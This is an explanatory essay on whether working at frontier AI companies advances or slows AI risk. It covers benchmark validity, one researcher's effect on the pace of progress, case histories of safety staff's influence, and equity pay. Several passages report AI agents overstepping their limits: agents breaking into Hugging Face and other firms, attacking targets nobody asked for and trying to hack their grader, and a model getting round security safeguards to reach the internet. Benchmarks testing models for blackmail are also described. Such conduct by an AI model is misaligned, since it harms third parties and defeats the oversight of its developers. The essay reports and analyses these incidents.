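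A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. How closely calibration correlates with accuracy can depend heavily on how calibration is measured. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Another, which removes the credit for being right more often, had a correlation of 0.20.

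More recent research has found the same problem in tests of AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A score that gave equal weight to accuracy on unsafe and harmless records correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, but the share of harmless records correctly cleared correlated with it at only 0.16. Under the benchmark's headline score, a program that always answers "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with usable results.

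Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would resort to blackmail or leak secrets in invented scenarios. More knowledgeable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44. They ran each model only once on each benchmark, and they warn that small samples can mislead. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when they tested 18 models.

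Safety benchmarks with the same stated aim often rank models quite differently, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with other tests of bias. Companies often report only this measure of bias when they release a model. A candidate who wants to know whether a safety team's work does more than make models smarter should therefore ask how the team measures success, and whether a larger model would have achieved the same result.

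### What one more researcher adds

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much a person speeds up AI just by joining the workforce. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers, *N*, raised to the power 0.4. Doubling the workforce then raises the pace by only about a third, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share limited computing power. If *N* is 5,000, one more researcher raises the pace by about 0.4 ÷ 5,000, or 0.008 per cent.

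| Change in the workforce | Change in pace | Effect on work that would take three years |
|---|---|---|
| One average researcher joins | +0.008% | 2 hours sooner |
| Thirty average researchers join | +0.24% | 2.6 days sooner |
| Someone 100 times as productive joins | +0.8% | 9 days sooner |
| 1,000 average researchers leave | −8.5% | 3.4 months later |

Both the exponent and the number of researchers are illustrative. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the average recruit would bring the result forward by five hours instead of two. The effect is smaller if the company would otherwise have hired someone else, and smaller still for a safety researcher, because only part of her work makes models more capable.

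The second row is a rough guide to how much fellowships might have contributed. In the hand count of alumni from nine programmes, around 30 worked at frontier AI companies outside the explicit safety teams. Even if all of them worked on capabilities and nobody else would have filled their jobs, they would bring AI forward by less than three days, unless some were exceptionally productive. The last row is more relevant to a boycott. If a fifth of the workforce left and nobody replaced them, three years of progress would take a few months longer.

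The case for recruiting people into AI safety multiplies tiny effects by enormous stakes, and a two-hour speedup should be counted the same way. Suppose an extra year of preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one percentage point. Losing two hours would then mean about 19,000 more deaths in expectation. In the earlier example, in which 10,000 recruits cut the risk by the same amount, each saved 8,000 lives. An average capabilities researcher would therefore do more than twice as much harm as a safety recruit does good. A safety researcher who speeds up AI a tenth as much would cause 1,900 expected deaths, and so still save about 6,100 lives on balance. These figures illustrate the reasoning and are not measurements.

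This model doesn't fit founders, because it assumes that one person joins and everything else stays the same. A founder raises money and hires people who might otherwise have worked outside AI. If a new company adds 500 researchers to the 5,000, three years of progress arrives about six weeks sooner. A founder can also show rivals what is possible. DeepMind put more resources into large language models because of GPT-3, and Google redirected much of its workforce in response to ChatGPT. Someone who proves that a method works a year before anyone else would have could bring the whole field forward by months. The model doesn't cover the pauses of 2026 either, because a few leaders decided what thousands of people would work on.

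Christiano's estimate of his own effect, a few tenths of a per cent, is what the model would give for someone who contributes as much as a few dozen average researchers. The largest plausible effects come from Amodei's decisions at OpenAI and from the founding of the companies, and hardly any recruits will make such decisions.

### Whether slower progress now would mean faster progress later

Some people who sped up AI thought they were preventing a hardware overhang, a build-up of computing power that would let developers suddenly catch up after holding back. Christiano thought this risk offset most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF. He preferred the first training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a company that already spends heavily has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

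Suppose a given sum buys twice as much computing power every two years. In one scenario, developers gradually raise spending on their largest model from $100 million to $10 billion over six years, and the computing power used to build it grows 800-fold, or about threefold each year. In another, they hold spending at $100 million for five years and then raise it to $10 billion in the sixth. Computing power then grows less than sixfold in the first five years and 141-fold in the last. Both scenarios reach the same computing power on the same date, but in the second, researchers have one year instead of six to study a range of increasingly powerful models.

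Christiano also thinks most of the effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones. If so, the extra early years in the second world are worth little. He guessed that avoiding this kind of sudden catch-up had done more good than the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI had advanced more slowly.

The example assumes that chips improve at the same rate in both worlds and that spending catches up completely. Neither is certain, since restraint would also reduce orders for chips, which could slow their improvement, and governments could use the slower years to write rules that prevent a sudden catch-up. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader asked whether it would be better for everyone to agree not to rush at that point either. The reader also thought that people should trust AI less as it becomes more advanced, and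 that relying on advanced AI for help with alignment is therefore risky.

The argument is also weaker now than it was in 2020, when a company could still raise its spending a hundredfold. Anthropic alone has since signed deals for $500 billion of computing power. If a company that already spends nearly all it can afford paused for two years, it could come back with about twice the computing power, on the same assumption about chips. That is far less than a 141-fold jump. The argument may therefore excuse some of what Amodei's group did at OpenAI, but it gives little support to someone taking a capabilities role in 2026.

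### When AI does much of the research

The two-hour estimate also assumes that people do the research. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the figure doesn't mean Claude has replaced a quarter of the researchers.

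If AI did supply 26 per cent of the industry's research labour, and its work were interchangeable with people's, the 5,000 researchers would be part of a workforce equivalent to about 6,800 people. One more researcher would then bring three years of progress forward by about an hour and a half instead of two hours. If AI instead made every researcher equally more productive and doubled the pace of progress, one more researcher would still add 0.008 per cent to that pace, but the same progress would take 18 months, so she would save only about an hour.

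Progress might also come to depend on the few people who choose experiments and judge the results. If there were 500 of them and AI did the rest of the work, adding one more would speed up progress by 0.08 per cent, a gain of 21 hours over three years. AI would then have reduced the influence of most capabilities staff while greatly increasing that of this small group. Anyone joining the group would probably do more harm than the average engineer if the company isn't careful.

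Each hour of acceleration could also become more harmful, because researchers would have less time to study each new model before the next one arrived. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI could speed up both capabilities and safety research, but that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. An AI system can try thousands of changes to raise a model's score on a mathematics test, but no comparable score shows whether a model will behave well when it has a chance to deceive its developers. The benchmark studies also show how easily people can mistake a poor measure for a good one.

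If safety research proves harder to automate, it will depend on people for longer than capabilities research will. An additional safety researcher would then become more valuable relative to an additional capabilities researcher, especially if she can devise better measures for AI systems to work towards. To use these measures, she would also need enough computing power and AI labour, and managers at frontier AI companies decide how much of either goes to safety.

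## Whether safety staff have changed what companies do

Safety-minded people have tried to change frontier AI companies by sitting on their boards, running research teams, writing safety rules and signing open letters. The companies have sometimes done what these people wanted, but a company may also be reacting to an accident, a lawsuit or a rival's promise. Insiders deserve credit only if the company's leaders would have decided differently without them.

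### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. A non-profit controlled the company at the time, and its directors were supposed to put the safe development of AI ahead of profit. Four of the six voted to remove him: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

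Altman's dismissal was only partly a revolt over safety, though people often describe it as one. The directors seem to have wanted a chief executive they could supervise, rather than slower development. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that they had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of product safety or the pace of development.

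Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Their motives included loyalty and concern for the value of their shares. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman had his job back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

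Insiders caused both the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive and his return. The directors had the legal power to replace him, but they needed the staff to keep the company running and had given them little reason to accept the decision. Nine in ten employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable. In less than a week, they brought back a man the directors had decided they couldn't trust, so a united staff can evidently overrule a board even without formal power.

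OpenAI has since created a safety committee of directors that can delay a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that protected the committee's role. State officials may therefore have done more to preserve this check than anyone inside the company.

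### The Superalignment team's computing power

After the board crisis, Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, no longer had a seat on the board. OpenAI had announced the team only four months earlier, in July 2023, and had given it four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of only the computing power it had secured by that date. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, the team's share would have been less than 1 per cent of the total after three years.

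OpenAI didn't deliver even that, Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people. According to the article, the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to a fifth. When Leike resigned that month, he said the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups.

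The team did get some research done first. In its best-known experiment, it used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own full ability. The team also helped launch $10 million in grants for outside researchers.

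The insiders got ten months of research done but didn't get the resources they had argued for. OpenAI had published no schedule for handing over the computing power, and outsiders could not check whether it did. Some of OpenAI's best-known researchers left, but their departures don't seem to have made it restore the team. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over some of the alignment work, followed Leike to Anthropic three months later. If Shlegeris is right that concerned staff are most useful where they are scarce, these moves reduced safety at OpenAI more than they improved it at Anthropic.

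### Whether responsible scaling policies spread and last

Written rules might stay in force after the staff who argued for them leave. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic promised to hold back any model dangerous enough to need safeguards the company didn't yet have, and to pause training if necessary. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic develop the policy, so outsiders share the credit.

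OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. This looks like the copying that Karnofsky hopes for, with Anthropic and METR providing the model, but governments also gave companies a reason to copy it. The British government had asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its own summit in November 2023, and it organised the Seoul promise with South Korea.

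Some of the rules affected products. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July. Companies can lose customers over such safeguards. In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's filters block so much legitimate biology that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

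In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Under the third version of its policy, it would no longer hold back without adequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Looser policies can therefore spread between companies too. The promise required little of Anthropic in 2023, because its models were far from the most dangerous levels, but by 2026 keeping it could have meant losing its place among the leaders.

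Safety-minded staff didn't all oppose the change. Karnofsky, whose job at Anthropic included work on the policy, publicly defended the new version, and Amodei told Calvin that the company needed the flexibility. People who think unilateral pauses achieve little can sincerely see the revision as an improvement, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's safety staff won or lost an argument about the pause.

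Anthropic replaced the old promise with goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met one goal, set in February, in October, three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method of getting past its filters for chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties that ran from April to September. This is useful work by safety staff, but Anthropic judged its own success, and meeting the goal didn't limit which models it could build.

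California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had played a key role in the bill and had argued for a stronger one. The law makes it harder for a company to abandon its policy altogether, but lets the company decide most of what the policy says. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains nothing binding on models it uses only internally. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took this as a sign that companies will give regulators one document and use another "for real".

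Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists safety as "a universal practice backstopped by law" among the goals by which the company judges itself. Nearly all the leading Western companies now publish a safety policy. But the promise that would have restrained Anthropic most, to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, lasted less than two and a half years and never became law.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

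In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz described it in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, which is a much smaller request than asking for a slowdown immediately. The letter did not commit anyone to stop work or resign.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack alarmed many people who had not been moved by the letter.

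In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved as badly as OpenAI's had. Amodei linked to the letter's website and used its title for his plan, but he didn't say that the signatories had persuaded him. He also said that a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so he didn't see how they would have used the extra time.

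The letter may still have helped. It showed chief executives that many of their employees would support a slowdown, which made proposing one less risky. It also gave the idea a name that didn't suggest a complete halt. But the Hugging Face attack came so soon afterwards that nobody can separate their effects, and Amodei gives more weight to the attack in his own account.

### OpenAI's pause and the model it shelved

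OpenAI paused work on its most powerful models in September after one of them got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in the Axios report *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Two months later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company had stopped training and evaluating these models to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The NDTV Profit article gives no figure for this cost.

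An incident clearly triggered this pause. OpenAI would have needed safety and security staff to investigate the incident and repair the safeguards, but that doesn't show that they could have stopped the training before something went wrong.

There is better evidence that safety staff influenced OpenAI's decision at the end of September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns voiced by OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Someone had to notice that behaviour and convince managers that it mattered more than a new product. The researchers probably changed the decision, but a summer of break-ins by AI agents had made their warnings hard to dismiss by giving managers reason to fear what would happen if the model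 misbehaved in public.

Withholding a model from release protects the public from its misuse, but the company still has the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described a debate at both companies over whether to keep the most powerful future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If an unreleased model helps to build its successor, staff who prevent its release may have done little to slow the company down.

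Mills's sources also suggest that staff have less influence than the shelved release implies. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These people chose to speak to a journalist, so they may be more worried or frustrated than their colleagues. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

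Employees also don't all want the same thing. Lotz wrote that Mills had found that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should give up their free will to AI. If safety-minded employees disagree about whether people should stay in charge, hiring more of them won't reliably push a company towards restraint.

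### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic said its own slowdown had not followed an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) presented the six-week delay in training the next model as a first step towards rules he wants Congress to impose on every developer. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus of 26 October about a delay of more than a month. Mills did not report the fears until 24 November, so their publication can't have caused the delay, though staff may have raised them inside the company much earlier.

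Besides the delay, Anthropic postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The engineers it moved to safety, security and related work came mainly from teams that train and run its models, and the next group includes senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Outsiders can understand what Anthropic gives up by moving these people, because they would otherwise have been making models more capable.

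Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delays costly. Six weeks is a long time if the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as he claims. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time, as UA.News noted. It had also released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but there is no sign that the delay frightened them.

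Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. If the new model makes that research 10 per cent faster than the old one did, the company loses 1.4 days of progress by waiting. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would lose 6 to 9 days of progress. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that he presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could end them as easily as it dropped its promise to pause.

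Staff pressure is hard to distinguish from the leaders' own views here, because Amodei has worked on AI safety for a decade. When he called for slower progress in an essay in September, Hubinger quoted it and wrote that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". In public, at least, Hubinger was supporting his chief executive rather than pressuring him. The sources don't show that staff forced the delay, but they do show that Anthropic had enough people who could do safety work to make use of it, which Amodei considers essential for a slowdown to be worthwhile.

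Even if the July letter caused the whole six-week delay, and the delay held back the entire industry, each of the 1,100 people who signed would have delayed AI by only about 55 minutes. In the earlier example, an average capabilities researcher brought AI forward by two hours over three years. On these figures, an engineer who signed the letter and kept training models would still have sped up AI overall. She would need a better reason for keeping her job, such as a real chance of getting the industry to accept a lasting limit.

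### Letting outside evaluators in

On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, which is the clearest recent example of one company copying another. By the end of the month, both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and agreed to independent evaluations of their safety controls.

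Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work inside the company. OpenAI described its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which all study how AI models behave or how they work internally. The most detailed terms each company has published differ considerably.

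| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Office space, company computers, and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | No prior approval needed | Two reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact |
| What can be removed | Limited categories, such as customer data and certain details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
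| What employees tell the evaluators | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

The details for METR come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The UA.News article also reported that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The Apollo terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz later concluded that neither company had given outsiders the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

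The rule about employees matters most for people in safety roles. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that a manager ignored her warning. If OpenAI won't confirm her account and Apollo can't find other evidence, Apollo can't publish what she said, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. An evaluator could give worried staff more influence by making their concerns public, but these terms often let the company prevent that.

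Other parts of OpenAI's programme are more encouraging. In September, Transluce reported that attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website resembled earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI, though it was not confident that OpenAI was responsible for the new attempts. OpenAI still invited Transluce in. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks on site, checking whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation by its models. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training.

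ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had admitted political pressure forced it to act. The passage it quoted says only that the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI was under political pressure, though. California sued it the same week, alleging that it had lost control of its AI in 80 incidents and that its culture put growth ahead of safety. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's earlier pledge, which had gone further.

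Amodei thinks staff and recruits are an important reason why companies copy one another's practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a recruit can influence several companies by accepting a job at one. But he names no company or practice, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

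Altman's immediate pledge fits Amodei's account, but it came so fast that recruits can hardly have caused it. Anthropic's promise, the Hugging Face attack and pressure from politicians are enough to explain it. As with responsible scaling policies, the idea spread quickly and became somewhat weaker as it spread.

### Companies with fewer safety staff

If safety staff change what companies do, companies with more of them should behave better. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, graded seven AI companies on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the best-known safety teams, got a C+, a C and a C− respectively. Meta and xAI each got a D, and xAI has almost no safety staff. But the grades partly measure research and published policies, which safety staff produce as part of their jobs, so a high grade doesn't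 show that a company gave up anything important.

The break-ins by AI models in 2026 allow a comparison of how companies behave under pressure. KTVU listed incidents at four of them.

| Company | What its model broke into | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Took responsibility about a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced what it found |
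| Google | Three companies, in May | Disclosed the break-ins in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal |
| Meta | One company | Blamed a misconfiguration in tests by an outside firm |

Anthropic responded best because it looked for the problem itself, though only after OpenAI's disclosure had suggested there might be one. Google doesn't fit the expected pattern, because it has a large and respected safety team but still waited for a journalist to ask. Anthropic's explanation was much like Meta's. In a letter to Congress, it blamed a misconfiguration and denied that its models had shown misaligned goals. It later backed away from that letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

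Even a consistent link between the number of safety staff and a company's conduct wouldn't show that the staff caused it. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they hired anyone, and their views attracted people who agreed with them. The company might have made many of the same decisions with ordinary engineers. Anthropic also sells mainly to businesses, which want reliable models, while Meta earns its money from advertising and has given away many of its models. With so few companies, nobody can separate the effects of these differences from the effect of safety staff.

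The comparison could also understate how useful safety staff are. Suppose Anthropic's staff raise their own company's safety by 4 points and, by developing a policy that others copy, raise Meta's by 1. The gap grows by only 3 points, although the staff have added 5 in total. A worried founder also isn't enough. Elon Musk has warned about AI for over a decade and signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but his company xAI employs hardly anyone to work on safety.

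Following one company as its staff changes avoids some of these problems. OpenAI lost many of its leading safety researchers in 2024 and loosened its safety framework the next year, as one would expect if those researchers had been restraining it. Yet in 2026 it paused training and shelved a finished model. By then its models were far more capable, a group of them had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI had other safety researchers to warn it. Staffing was therefore only one of several changes that could explain OpenAI's decisions.

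Better evidence would come from records of individual decisions. Evaluators who work inside a company could record, for each important model, who asked for a delay, when they asked, and what managers had planned beforehand. METR's access at Anthropic may be good enough to try this. If managers repeatedly changed their plans after a warning from staff and before any incident became public, that would be much stronger evidence that safety staff had changed the company.

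## How pay, secrecy and colleagues affect the judgement of staff

Some critics think that working at a frontier AI company changes safety-minded people more than they change the company. A researcher who joins partly to raise objections may come to share her managers' views. Or she may still disagree but keep quiet, because she doesn't want to lose her shares or break a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can't easily tell which has happened, and in both cases the company loses her criticism.

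### What staff lose by leaving

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, or in options to buy shares later at a fixed price. Employees usually earn these in instalments over about four years, and if they leave early they lose any they haven't yet earned. 80,000 Hours warns that these "golden handcuffs" lead some people to stay at AI companies longer than they think they should.

Suppose an engineer joins an AI company with a grant of shares worth $1.2 million, which vests evenly over four years, and the share price triples in her first year. She now owns $900,000 of shares and, at that price, will get another $2.7 million if she stays for three more years. Her salary is $350,000, and a government institute offers her $150,000. Moving would cost her $3.3 million over those three years, of which $600,000 is salary.

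Criticising the company in public could also cost her money. If it raised her chance of being fired by 10 percentage points, and she would go to the institute if fired, her expected loss would be $330,000. If the criticism lowered the share price by 1 per cent, she would lose another $36,000, and every colleague who holds shares would lose money too.

The real sums at Anthropic are larger. On 30 September 2026, holders of its options had paper gains of $119 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. About $73 billion of that had vested, and holders had to stay at the company to collect the other $46 billion. Anthropic also gives staff restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported that, at the end of June, the company still had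 $23.7 billion of these to record as an expense, over an average of about two years.

Anthropic doesn't disclose individual holdings, so outside firms have used models to estimate them. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees, or 96 per cent of the workforce, had more than $1 million in equity, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. The research firm Sacra counted only vested equity and estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million. If both estimates are roughly right, more than 2,000 employees would have to stay at Anthropic for their vested equity to reach $1 million.

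Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so more than four in five have been there for less than two years. On a four-year vesting schedule, these newer employees have earned less than half of their first equity grant. Many early employees, by contrast, already own enough to resign and never work again. Hill thinks nearly 600 people hold more than $100 million each. If one of them stays in a job they have come to doubt, the reason is more likely to be loyalty or belief in the company than more money.

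Before a company lists on a stock exchange, its staff can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. People who sold in Anthropic's April round got $25.91 a share, less than a third of the $83 listing price seven months later, so they may be more reluctant to sell next time. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reported that OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but may not list until 2027.

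Anthropic's staff also couldn't sell all their shares when the company listed. Employees other than the founders could sell 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results. After that, most must use a trading plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many of them face a 60-day wait, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The plans reduce the risk of insider trading, so executives can share sensitive information with staff more freely, which helps safety researchers who need to know what the company intends. But if a researcher learns something alarming, most of her wealth will still depend on the share price while she decides whether to object.

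A safety researcher can also affect the share price through her own work. Carlsmith pointed out that an outsider who owns AI stocks has a conflict of interest too, but an employee with influence over safety decisions can directly trade safety against the value of her shares. The conflict can outlast the job if she keeps her shares, and governments and independent evaluators may then hesitate to hire her. Pledging the shares to charity weakens the personal motive, but she still wants the price to rise so that she has more to give.

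Anthropic's employees may get to vote on whether to keep one of its safeguards, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and can appoint most of its directors. All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*) that the founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded that they could overrule the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated its board without such a vote.

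### Whether money changes beliefs

An employee might keep quiet about her beliefs to protect her shares, but money can also affect what she believes. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of students to negotiate a settlement in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Both read the same file and were offered a bonus for accurately guessing what a judge had awarded.

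The plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $18,600 higher than the defendants' when the students knew their roles before they read the file, but only about $6,900 higher when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their roles beforehand seems to have changed how the students read the evidence, even though they were paid to be accurate.

This was a short exercise with small stakes, so it can't show how much years of employment would change someone's beliefs. But it suggests that people should work out what they think about AI risk before they accept a job. Carlsmith published many of his core views before he joined Anthropic, and wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there. Anyone can compare his later writing with those statements. Most recruits leave no such record, so even they may not notice if their views change.

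### Agreements that keep staff quiet

Leaving OpenAI used to put shares that people had already earned at risk. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed, and that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. The engineer in the earlier example would risk her $900,000 by refusing, on top of the $2.7 million she gives up by leaving.

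Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, had already refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

Because the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from one who had promised not to complain. The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they approved of it. Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith called this bad and thought a comment about the agreements by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, was misleading, though McCandlish later clarified it. Anthropic has stopped using the agreements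 and no longer enforces the old ones.

Staff still can't disclose confidential information. Companies have good reasons for this, since details of an unreleased model could help a rival or a criminal. But a safety researcher may then be free to say she is worried yet unable to describe the test result that worried her, so politicians hear her conclusion without the evidence that would help them judge it.

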